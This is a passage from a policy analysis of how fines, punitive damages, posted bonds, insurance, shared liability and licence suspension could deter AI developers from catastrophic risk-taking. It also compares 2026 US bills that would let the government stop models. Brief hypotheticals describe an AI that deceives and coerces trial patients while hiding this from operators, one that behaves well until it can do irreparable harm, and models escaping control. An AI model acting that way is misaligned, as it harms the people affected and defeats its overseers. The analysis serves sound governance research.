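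The largest AI developers present the opposite problem, because they can easily afford today's maximum fines. None of the studies of limited assets tests how such companies respond to fines. The plants in Akey and Appel's study and the oil producers in Boomhower's took too little care because they could not be made to pay, so these studies do not show that a rich company ignores small fines.

In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of what deters corporate crime, and sorted them into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of these. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and the results varied with the type of study. Punitive sanctions, the category closest to fines, had no significant effect. The researchers recommend a mixture of measures, similar to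 the criminologist John Braithwaite's "responsive regulation", in which a regulator starts with persuasion and becomes harsher if a company does not cooperate.

The deterrence condition also predicts little effect if the companies in those studies faced fines below their gains or expected to escape them, so the results do not prove that fines fail. Under those conditions, better inspection would work where harsher punishment did not, because it raises *q*, the probability that the offender pays. Becker reported a similar pattern for ordinary crime.

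The evidence behind the meta-analysis is also weak. An evidence map by 3ie, an organisation that evaluates development research, gives Schell-Busey and colleagues its "low" confidence rating. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, praised their diligence and the number of useful studies they had found, but thought the studies had limits for most of the tests. Schell-Busey and the same colleagues later argued in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (2018) that pooling studies is problematic when the subject is as loosely defined as corporate crime. Studies of late tax filings and price-fixing may both count, although the gains and the chances of being caught are very different.

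The meta-analysis also cannot show whether very large fines work. For *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), the longer review from the same project, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues searched for studies only up to the summer of 2012. That was before the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 and €4.3 billion in 2018 in competition cases.

A small fine may increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres began charging parents 10 shekels, then about $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Lateness rose until it was about twice as common as before. The six centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but lateness stayed high. There was no such rise at the four centres that never had a fine.

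One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but with the fine they felt they were paying for a service. Another is that they had not known what the centre would do to persistent latecomers, and they learned from the fine that it would do nothing worse. The second explanation seems more relevant to AI companies. A developer's lawyers may be nervous about a vague legal duty but reassured by a clause that sets the fine for a breach at $1 million.

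The day-care result is limited evidence about how companies respond to fines. The study covered only ten centres, and parents who see a teacher every day have a personal relationship that a company does not have with a regulator. The fine was also trivial for the parents, so the result gives no reason to expect a large fine to backfire. A drafter can reduce the risk that a fine will backfire by stating that the conduct is forbidden whether or not the company pays, and by allowing courts to order the company to stop.

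### From many accidents to a single catastrophe

All these studies count things that happen often. Before the bond requirement, departing firms in Texas left about 16 orphan wells a month, and afterwards about three. Nobody could measure a fine's effect on the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe this way. If five developers each had a 1 percent chance of causing one in any year, and a new fine halved that chance, the probability of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would be about 78 percent with the fine and 61 percent without it. Ten years without a catastrophe would be likely in both cases, and so would be only weak evidence that the fine had worked.

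Researchers could instead count the breaches that might lead to a catastrophe, such as skipped tests or false reports. These are more frequent, so a study could compare them before and after a rise in penalties, much as Boomhower did with violations. But a fall in breaches may be a poor measure of the fall in danger. In Texas, violations of the water rules fell by about a quarter and blowouts by more than half, even though the same law presumably caused both. For AI, a fall in breaches could easily overstate the fall in danger, because companies might start meeting deadlines, which costs them little, but keep skipping the few tests that would delay a valuable release.

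AI also differs from these industries in how much a company could gain by taking the risk. A Texas operator saved thousands of dollars by leaving a well open, but this did not help it capture the oil market. Oil firms there sold the same product at a world price, so a careful firm could not lose everything to a careless one. An AI developer in a race may believe it could lose everything to a less careful rival. If so, a penalty that cut orphan wells by 65 percent might deter an AI company much less, even if the penalty were as large relative to the company's assets.

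Governments also improved these rules after seeing them fail. Congress passed the Superfund law after chemicals seeped out of a buried dump at Love Canal, in New York state, where the clean-up took 21 years and cost $400 million. Texas introduced bonds in 1991 but let operators with clean records pay $100 a year instead, and operators chose that option in about three-quarters of renewals over the next decade. The legislature closed this loophole only after that. In 2013, a train carrying crude oil exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. The railway had $25 million of liability insurance against damage estimated at $200 million, and it went bankrupt. Other railways, insurers and governments could still learn from that disaster, whereas nobody could raise the fine and try again after an unrecoverable catastrophe.

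Even a law as successful as the Texas bond requirement might leave too much risk when the harm cannot be undone. If developers make 100 risky releases, each with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 percent. Cutting the risk of each release by 65 percent, the same percentage by which orphan wells fell, lowers that chance to 30 percent. For oil wells, a fall of that size is a great improvement because the state can afford to plug the orphan wells that remain.

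## Making developers pay more, or pay before the catastrophe

The developer in the worked example would skip its safety test unless it faced a fine of about $40 billion, and no American law on frontier AI allows a fine close to that. A legislature could raise the maximum, but the company still couldn't pay more than it is worth. Some proposals would therefore charge developers for near misses, or secure the money before a catastrophe from the developer, its rivals or an insurer.

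### Fines that grow with revenue, gain or time

A fine set as a share of worldwide revenue, as in Europe, depends on what the company earns now, but the company races for what it hopes to earn later. The law could instead take a share of later revenue. In the earlier example, where a developer the size of OpenAI gained a five-year lead, the $24 billion fine is a full year's revenue but only about 18 percent of what the company would earn over the five years. A fine set as a share of later revenue would also rise if the lead proved more valuable than expected. But payment would be delayed, and the company could fail or move its income elsewhere before it had paid.

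A fine set at a multiple of the gain fits the deterrence condition more closely. American securities law already lets a court fine an insider trader up to three times the profit made or the loss avoided. Such a fine deters whenever the multiple is at least 1/q, however large the gain, so a triple fine is enough if the state imposes and collects it at least a third of the time. If q is 50 percent, a triple fine deters even if the court finds only two-thirds of the true gain.

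An insider trader's profit is easy to work out from share prices, though. A developer's gain is mostly a lead over its rivals, which a court would have to estimate from internal forecasts or changes in the company's valuation. A company also still cannot pay more than it is worth, so one worth $500 billion that gains $400 billion could not pay three times its gain.

Daily fines suit gains that build up daily. If an early release earns a developer $200 million a month, or about $6.7 million a day, a fine of $13.4 million a day with a 50 percent chance of enforcement deters it, however long the breach lasts. Daily fines are weaker when the developer's lead outlasts the breach, because the developer keeps gaining after the fine stops. A drafter could reduce this problem by letting the fine run until the developer has withdrawn the model and passed the test, instead of stopping it when the developer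 finishes a late test. The fine would have to be about $110 million a day to reach $40 billion within a year.

### Fines too large for the courts or the economy

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "excessive fines". In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller failed to declare $357,144 in cash before leaving the country, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The Supreme Court did not allow this, because the penalty was grossly disproportionate to the offence. The money was lawful, and the government had lost only the information that the cash was leaving the country. In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the Court held that the ban on excessive fines also applies to the states.

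A developer fined $40 billion for skipping a test could argue that it, too, had only deprived the government of information. The government would reply that the offence was imposing a 1 percent chance of $10 trillion in harm, and that the fine is less than half of the expected harm of $100 billion. A legislature could strengthen that reply by writing its estimate of the danger into the law and reserving the largest fines for developers that acted knowingly.

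The Supreme Court has not decided whether the clause protects companies. Colorado's highest court held in 2019 that it does, in the case of a motel that had accrued $841,200 in daily fines for not carrying compulsory insurance for its workers. But the court held that judges should consider whether each day's fine is excessive, not whether the total is. Other courts need not follow Colorado, but if they did, a daily fine would be easier to defend than a single large one.

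Even a lawful fine can do too much damage, since hospitals and banks may depend on the offender's models. Friedman adds that the offender might be close to a safety breakthrough, and that if the company failed, its staff and technology could pass to less scrupulous owners, including foreign competitors.

The state could avoid some of this by taking shares instead of cash, which the law professor John Coffee proposed in 1981 as an "equity fine". For example, a company worth $500 billion would issue the state new shares amounting to 8 percent of the company. Existing shareholders would lose $40 billion, but the company would keep its cash and staff. This would suit a young developer with a high valuation but little cash. The state would need to sell the shares soon, or it would profit from the race it was trying to slow. An equity fine doesn't raise the firm-value cap, but it makes the threat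 of taking a large part of the company's value more credible.

### Charging a small accident for the catastrophe it could have been

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, tries to make developers pay for an unrecoverable catastrophe through lawsuits over accidents that people survive. In the paper's example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its operators. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm and sue.

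Ordinary damages come to $10 million. But the company probably couldn't have been confident, when it deployed the system, that the failure would be so limited. If the jury finds that deployment carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm was $2 billion. Weil would add that $2 billion as punitive damages, or $20 million for each patient.

The general formula is in a forum post by Weil, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

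*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff. N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, which is $2 billion in this example. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and CT is the total of those damages for everyone the system hurts. Here, CP/CT is 1 percent for each patient. EP is an elasticity that measures how closely this kind of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 percent. EA is the average elasticity across all the injuries.

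In Weil's example every patient suffers the same kind of injury, so EP/EA is 1. Suppose instead that the system deceived only 50 of the patients and gave the other 50 a wrong dose through a simple mistake. Preventing the deception would do much more to prevent a catastrophe than correcting the doses would. With elasticities of 1 and 0.2, the average is 0.6:

| Injury | Elasticity (EP) | Ordinary damages per patient | Punitive damages per patient | Punitive damages for the group |
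|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived into the trial | 1 | $100,000 | $33.3 million | $1.67 billion |
| Given the wrong dose | 0.2 | $100,000 | $6.7 million | $0.33 billion |

The developer still owes $2 billion in total. Halving the patients' injuries without making a catastrophe less likely would have saved it $5 million in ordinary damages and nothing in punitive damages, while halving the catastrophic risk would have saved it $1 billion.

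Weil suggests that specialists estimate N by testing the system. For each route to catastrophe, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of taking it and the chance that a capable system would do so, then multiply the two. In the example, 10 percent times 2 percent gives 0.2 percent. The sum over all routes is a minimum, because testers will miss some. The jury should use the figure that a reasonable developer would have reached when it deployed the system, and should not raise it because an accident happened.

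The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a more mechanical rule, in which damages rise steeply with the number of warning signs from a fixed list. Weil replied in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that many of the signs are matters of degree, so juries would still need to use their judgment.

American law restricts punitive damages in two ways. Courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, which a victim of an AI accident could seldom prove, and the Constitution limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned punitive damages of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be valid. The $2 billion in punitive damages that Weil wants the developer to pay is 200 times the patients' compensation. Nine times the compensation would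 be $90 million, less than a twentieth of what Weil proposes.

Weil can cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would be outside it. Weil doubts that courts will adopt his proposal on their own. A state legislature could abolish the malice requirement, and he thinks a clear statute might ease the constitutional problem by warning companies in advance. Making the charge a civil penalty owed to the state might also help, because courts would then probably judge whether it was proportionate to the offence instead of comparing it with the victims' compensation.

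### Accidents that never come, or that companies prevent too cheaply

The scheme works only if developers expect a survivable accident before a catastrophe. In the worked example, N is $100 billion. If the developer sees a 20 percent chance of an accident that leads to an award of that size, it expects to pay $20 billion, which equals its gain from racing. If it sees only a 5 percent chance, it expects to pay $5 billion, so it skips the test.

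The formula can partly correct for this. Weil defines CT as the harm expected at deployment, though he suggests courts could simply measure the harm done. Taken literally, his definition makes awards larger when accidents are rare. If the accident had a 5 percent chance, CT is a twentieth of the actual damage and the punitive award grows from $100 billion to $2 trillion. The developer can lose only $500 billion, so it expects to pay $25 billion, which is still enough. Below a 4 percent chance, no award is enough. A fine has the same minimum, but it applies to the chance of detection rather than the chance of a warning accident.

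Weil told AXRP that there need not be many accidents, or any at all, as long as companies expect them. If the threat worked perfectly, nobody would ever pay. He accepts that the threat fails for dangers that give no warning, such as a system that behaves well until it can do irreparable harm.

Companies could also make small accidents rarer without making the catastrophe less likely. If courts awarded $100 billion after any accident, a developer that cut the chance of one from 20 to 5 percent would save $15 billion on average, even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same. Weil replies that damages should depend on how much precautions against the small harm also reduce the large one, and EP is meant to ensure this. In the clinical trial example, the developer would gain five times as much from ending the deception as from ending the wrong doses.

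That reply is only partly successful, because the formula divides EP by the average elasticity, EA. If every injury had an elasticity of 0.2, EP/EA would be 1 for all of them, and the developer would owe the full $2 billion for accidents that have little to do with the catastrophe, giving it a strong incentive to suppress them. Multiplying by EP alone would weaken that incentive but also cut the total to $400 million. No weighting can get much deterrence from small accidents that are only loosely connected to the catastrophe.

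Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes a different criticism. Juries' estimates would vary so much that a developer might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in preventing harm. Weil answers that errors don't matter if they are unbiased, because companies respond to the average award. This answer fails for the largest risks, because a developer can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose the right figure is $100 billion, and juries award $1 trillion in one case out of ten and nothing in the rest. The average award is correct, but a developer worth $500 billion expects to pay only $50 billion.

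Weil responds to doubts about whether anyone could know N by pointing out that every safety policy relies on some estimate of the danger, and that a jury at least has a real failure to study. This is a fair reply to regulators who have to decide how strict a safety standard should be, but a weaker one to supporters of conduct-triggered fines, because a fine can exceed the developer's gain without agreement on the probability of catastrophe.

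### A fee for each training run

Trout proposes charging developers for risk before any accident happens. They would pay the government a fee before each large training run. The government would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate in a regular survey how likely each disaster is.

To encourage honest answers, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum. Experts would each give an estimate and predict what the others will say, and they would earn more for answers that are more common than predicted. Because developers have a reason to understate the danger, Trout would exclude a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee and make sure that independent experts formed a large majority. The fees would help fund safety research.

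The developer pays the fee before anything goes wrong, so the fee works even for extinction if the government is willing to put a price on that outcome. In the worked example, the fee would be $100 billion, five times the $20 billion gain from racing, so the developer would run the test if doing so lowered the fee enough.

Trout's proposed fee may not reward developers for taking precautions. He criticises the nuclear industry's old indemnity fees because they depended on a plant's power output, which gave operators no reason to run it more carefully. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on the amount of computing used, adjusted for the efficiency of the software. Unless the experts also rated each developer's precautions, a careful company and a careless one would pay the same for equally large models. Weil raised this problem in an interview with AXRP, noting that two models of the same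 size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it.

### Money posted in advance

A posted bond is a simpler way to collect early. The developer deposits money with a third party before it trains or releases a model, and forfeits the money if it breaks a stated rule. If detection, proof and collection each succeed 80 percent of the time, q is about 51 percent. With the money already in escrow, collection is almost certain and q rises to 64 percent. The sum needed to outweigh a $20 billion gain falls from $39 billion to about $31 billion. A bond also prevents the owners from paying the money out to themselves before a risky release, though it can't help if the company never had the money.

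The regulator should probably set the sum before each major release, based on the developer's likely gain. A figure fixed in the statute would soon be out of date, as happened with bonds for oil wells. If the sum were based on the worldwide cost of a catastrophe, as in Tan's formula for a forfeiture, no company could pay it.

A developer should forfeit the bond for something that is easy to prove and happens before any harm, such as releasing a model without a safety certificate. If the developer forfeits it only after a catastrophe, the bond adds no deterrent when the developer would lose everything anyway. The law could also put the burden of proof on the developer by returning the money only after an independent tester confirms that the required test took place. A developer that skipped the test would then have to deceive the tester to get its money back. If the two sides disagreed, the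 money could stay in escrow until a court decided.

Much would depend on the tester's independence. Weil (2026) warns in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers would normally choose and pay the private verifiers envisaged in the FRONTIER Act and similar schemes. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities could shop around for a favourable rating. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the tester and charging the developer for the work.

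Bonds of this size would tie up a lot of capital. If a company could earn 12 percent a year on its money and the escrow account paid 4 percent, a $31 billion bond would cost it about $2.5 billion a year. A developer worth $500 billion could afford that. One worth $20 billion couldn't post the bond and would have to avoid the most dangerous work. That would make the market less competitive, but it may be what the legislature wants.

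*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes a related instrument, the catastrophe bond, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors buy the bond, and their money is held in a separate account as collateral. The developer pays them a yearly fee. If a defined disaster happens, the investors lose their money, which is used to pay for the damage.

Reti and Weil estimate that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would want to be paid 10 to 14 percent a year in return. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the fees would support $350 million to $500 million of cover, which might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within a few years. Even $5 billion is only 0.05 percent of the $10 trillion catastrophe in the worked example.

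These bonds would influence developers through the fee, which would rise or fall with an independent index of each company's safety practices. The developer pays the fee whether or not a disaster happens, so this part of the scheme doesn't depend on anyone surviving. But at the scale Reti and Weil describe, doubling a careless developer's fee would cost it $10 million a year, which is trivial compared with a $20 billion gain from racing.

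Their discussion of when to release the money is more useful for designing a forfeitable bond. A court judgment is accurate but slow, while a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources, allows quick action but is hard to define well. They suggest using such an event to freeze the money and having a court decide who gets it.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

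Other reformers would keep liability for actual harm and make it harder to avoid. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would make frontier developers strictly liable, even if they had been careful, if their models kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

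If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could claim the whole sum from any of them. This partly loosens the firm-value cap when a small company adapts a large company's model. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes. The state could also seek a civil penalty of up to $5 million per violation, with no maximum if the catastrophe involved critical infrastructure.

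The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), predicts that strict liability will give developers "a powerful incentive" to make models safe before release. That is plausible for disasters a company can pay for. But the bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance or set money aside, and nobody owes anything until the catastrophe has happened. If the company is bankrupt, removing the limit on its penalty doesn't increase what it can pay.

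Compulsory insurance would make an insurer's money available in addition to the developer's, but it needs the support of liability law, because a company that nobody can sue successfully has little to insure against. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), researchers at the Institute for Law & AI warned that insurance probably won't make companies bear the cost of their risks unless they are liable for those risks.

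Nuclear power is the usual precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of American nuclear plants to buy insurance and limits what they can owe. Each plant carries about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors have to contribute, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that.

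*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a similar arrangement for AI. In practice, a company's liability already ends at what it owns, so setting the legal limit well above that and requiring the company to insure up to it raises the amount at stake. Trout doubts that a limit far above $200 billion would make developers any more careful, though it might make them reduce their activity. Weil rejects the nuclear precedent because regulators knew how to make reactors safe by other means, while nobody knows how to do that for very capable AI. He wants developers and their insurers to bear as much of the extreme risk as possible.

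The size of the insurance industry limits both approaches. In his 2025 paper on regulation by insurance, Trout asked whether developers could pay a judgment of $20 billion, which he thought was about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Based on mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt. He was unsure about OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion, and thought that Anthropic, valued at about $60 billion, might survive by raising more money. Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's assets were software and the skills of employees who could leave.

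By early 2026 investors valued both companies far more highly, so a $20 billion policy would have added only about 2 percent to what OpenAI had at stake and 5 percent to what Anthropic had. In the worked example, $20 billion of insurance at a fair premium would raise the developer's expected cost from $5 billion to $5.2 billion. Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem. He doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and thought the race for market share mattered more.

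Insurers might do more good through the conditions they impose. If a developer needs insurance to release a model, an insurer can block the release by refusing cover, or require tests and inspections before providing it. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would use this power well. Cyber insurers had little data, relied on questionnaires, and mostly set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so customers gained little by improving their security. Some also supplied lawyers who discouraged investigators from writing down what had gone wrong, in case the victims sued.

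Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that nuclear insurers did much better with very little data. By the 1970s they priced serious accidents at about one in every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report had put the figure at one in 20,000. Even a crude premium based on a company's size would make rapid expansion more expensive. These are reasonable grounds for hope about large accidents, but not about the very worst. Weil concedes that extreme catastrophes would hardly affect the premium, because they would bankrupt the insurer too, and it has no more reason than the developer to worry about losses it could never pay.

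Large companies may also insure themselves through a subsidiary, called a captive, as Google and Microsoft already do. The parent then meets the legal requirement without any outsider checking its work. Trout would ban captives from providing this cover and encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own.

The law professor Mark Geistfeld, in an abstract posted on LexBlog, points out that many victims already have health insurance or other coverage. Strict liability makes companies insure the same injuries again, and customers pay for it through higher prices. His objection is strongest for ordinary injuries and much weaker for a disaster that would overwhelm the victims' insurers.

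### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman's shared residual liability would extend the nuclear industry's pooling to AI. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Five companies worth $500 billion each could in principle pay $2.5 trillion, which is only a quarter of the damage in the worked example.

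The extra money matters less for deterrence than the reason it gives companies to care how the others behave. The developer that skips the test still stands to lose only its own $500 billion, but each of its four rivals now also faces a 1 percent chance of losing everything. That is an expected loss of $5 billion each, or $20 billion together, which exactly equals the developer's gain from racing. The four would therefore have good reason to press it to run the test, or even to pay it to do so. Friedman suggests that they might agree on shared safety practices and outside audits, with an exemption from competition law if necessary.

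Nuclear power offers some evidence that this can happen. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. Trout recounts that when one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. But nuclear operators were not competing for each other's customers, and AI developers would be much more reluctant to let rivals inspect their work.

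Shared liability could also backfire in a race. A developer that has to pay for a rival's catastrophe faces a large loss whether it releases first or waits, so the loss doesn't affect its choice between the two, just as ruin doesn't in Tan's model. A developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals would have even more reason to get ahead of them. Shared liability therefore needs to be paired with an effective way to stop a careless rival, such as agreed inspections.

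Friedman considers the objection that companies will take more risks if rivals share the cost. The simplest safeguard is for rivals to pay only after the responsible company has lost everything. If the government wanted to keep that company in business, it could make rivals start paying before that point and have the company repay them over time.

### When one precaution prevents both disasters

Liability for actual harm cannot deter developers from risking a catastrophe that would leave nobody to collect, whoever is supposed to pay. Weil replies that many precautions against smaller disasters also reduce the risk of the worst ones. His examples are protecting models from theft, containing them during tests and monitoring what they do. In July 2026, a security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, exposed weakened safeguards and a failure of containment.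 He argues that the gravest scenarios would involve the same failures.

The worked example shows how much overlap this requires. Suppose the catastrophe is extinction, so no one can sue for it, and skipping the test also creates a 20 percent chance of a survivable accident costing $100 billion. The developer can pay for that accident, so its expected liability is $20 billion, the same as its gain from racing. Ordinary liability would then be just enough to make the developer run the test, which would also protect everyone from extinction. If the chance of that accident were 2 percent, the expected liability would be $2 billion and the developer would skip the test.

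The argument also fails if there is a cheaper way to prevent only the smaller accident. For a few million dollars, a developer might block questions about known pathogens and avoid most of its expected liability, without reducing the risk that a more capable system escapes its control. Weil accepts that this could happen but sees no strong reason to think it likely. An insurer would probably be satisfied with the filter, because its policy would never have to pay out for an escape. A conduct-triggered fine or a posted bond could require the expensive test directly.

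## Taking away licences and punishing executives

The sanctions discussed so far take money from companies. A government can also revoke a developer's licence, as it can with a bank or a nuclear plant, or punish the managers who chose to break the rule. A capped fine has little effect on the company's future business or on those managers.

### What a developer loses with its licence

Losing a licence costs a company the profits it would have earned with it. If L is the value of those profits, revocation deters a developer when

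*q × L ≥ G*

where G is still the racing gain and q is now the chance that the state takes the licence away. Suppose the $500 billion developer in the worked example does nothing except frontier AI, so a permanent ban would leave it worthless. Its racing gain is $20 billion, so q has to be at least 4 percent, the same minimum as for the largest fine the company could pay. (If the ban also wipes out the extra profit from skipping the test, the minimum is 3.8 percent.)

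L grows with the developer's potential profits, but a fixed fine doesn't. Suppose frontier AI becomes four times as profitable, so that the developer is worth $2 trillion and its racing gain is $80 billion. A $40 billion fine that the state imposes half the time is now far too small, but revocation still works if q is 4 percent. The legislature doesn't have to estimate the gain or keep updating the size of a penalty.

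L still can't exceed what the business is worth, so revocation, like a fine, works badly against a start-up that stands to gain many times its present value. Revocation can also cost a diversified company less than a fine could. A technology group worth $4 trillion, of which $500 billion comes from frontier AI, would lose only the $500 billion.

The owners might recover some of their loss by selling the developer's assets. If the developer in the worked example could sell its models and chips to a licensed rival for $300 billion, revocation would cost it $200 billion and the minimum q would rise to 10 percent. A drafter can make such a sale less useful by having the ban still apply to the model after it is sold. Under the July text of Representative Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), an emergency order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helps them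 get round it. Unless the order provides otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

### Suspending a model for longer than the breach saved

A temporary suspension can deter too. If skipping a test lets a developer release a model 30 days early, and the state catches half of such breaches, a 60-day suspension takes away 30 days on average, as many as the developer gained. The required length is the number of days saved divided by q. It doesn't depend on how much each day is worth, so the same clause would deter developers of different sizes. In the earlier example of a model that adds 10 percent to revenue, 60 days off the market would cost a developer of OpenAI's size $400 million and Alphabet about $6.7 billion.

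The suspension has to last longer than the developer needs to correct the violation. If the state halts the model only until the developer has run the 30-day test, the developer loses its head start if caught and keeps it otherwise, so it can still expect to gain by skipping the test. Emergency orders under the July FRONTIER Act have this weakness, because the Secretary of Commerce must lift them once the developer has met the conditions or the danger has passed. That makes sense for a power meant to prevent harm, but a legislature that also wants to deter violations would have to add a further period of suspension as punishment.

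A shorter suspension might be enough to deter a developer in a race, since rivals can overtake it while its model is off the market. But if the early release has already won customers who will stay for years, the developer may keep most of its gain even after a long suspension.

A licensing rule also makes one kind of breach much easier to detect. Outsiders may never learn that a company skipped a test, but anyone can see that it has released a model without approval. If q is 90 percent instead of 50, the suspension in the example needs to last only 33 days. Internal use of an unapproved model would be much harder to spot.

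### Who could stop a model under the American proposals

Several bills and drafts from 2026 would let the federal government stop a model, but they differ in who decides and what has to go wrong first.

| Proposal | Approval needed before release? | Who could stop a model | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Commerce Department | The model is dangerous or lacks approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The model must meet government standards | Secretary of Commerce | Unacceptable danger, or an emergency |
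| FRONTIER Act (July text) | No, only registration | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | No | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Foreseeable and imminent risk of large-scale harm |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Department of Homeland Security | Emergencies such as loss of control |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to ordinary licensing. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It would have private verification organisations assess models, whereas the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators do so, even before a company used a model internally. The SAFE draft would also let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, unlike most of its other rules. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says these powers are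 reserved for "a serious and immediate danger".

The July FRONTIER Act has a rule that resembles a licence: a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model unless it has registered, though registering only takes a form and a fee. The Act's real power is in its emergency orders. The Secretary can issue a provisional order that takes effect on receipt and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. After receiving an order, it can demand a hearing and appeal to the federal courts. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary has to justify the order at the hearing.

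A final order, which lasts 90 days, can be issued only after any hearing has ended and while the provisional order is still in force. If a hearing ran past the 45th day, the provisional order would lapse, and the Secretary would need materially different facts to issue another provisional order. A drafter could prevent this by keeping the provisional order in force until the hearing ends. Trahan's later revision of the bill may have changed these rules.

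The draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which *Politico* published in October 2026, would make a model harder to stop. As Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports, the danger would have to involve more than $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend the model. (Under the July FRONTIER Act, too, no other federal body could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.)

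*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would decide without deferring to the department or the independent evaluators. Those evaluators would need no licence, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering developers the least demanding checks. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including security and failures of containment. After the criticism, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would revise it.

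The drafts differ mainly in whether the model stays on while the developer and the government argue. Under the July FRONTIER Act it can be off during the hearing, so a mistaken order could lose the developer up to 45 days of business. Anthropic's draft presumably leaves the model on until the court rules, which exposes the public to the danger if the delay is a mistake. When the danger is an unrecoverable catastrophe, a mistaken delay is far worse than a mistaken shutdown, though a developer that distrusts the government has good reason to fear the shutdown.

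Two other proposals are less detailed. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced a bill that would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

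Most of these powers apply only in an emergency, so the government could use them to stop a dangerous model but not to withhold a developer's next approval as punishment for an earlier false report. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that the state demand extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone starts developing the most dangerous systems. A company would then need the regulator's trust for every new project, so it would lose more by deceiving the regulator.

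### Whether a government would carry out the threat

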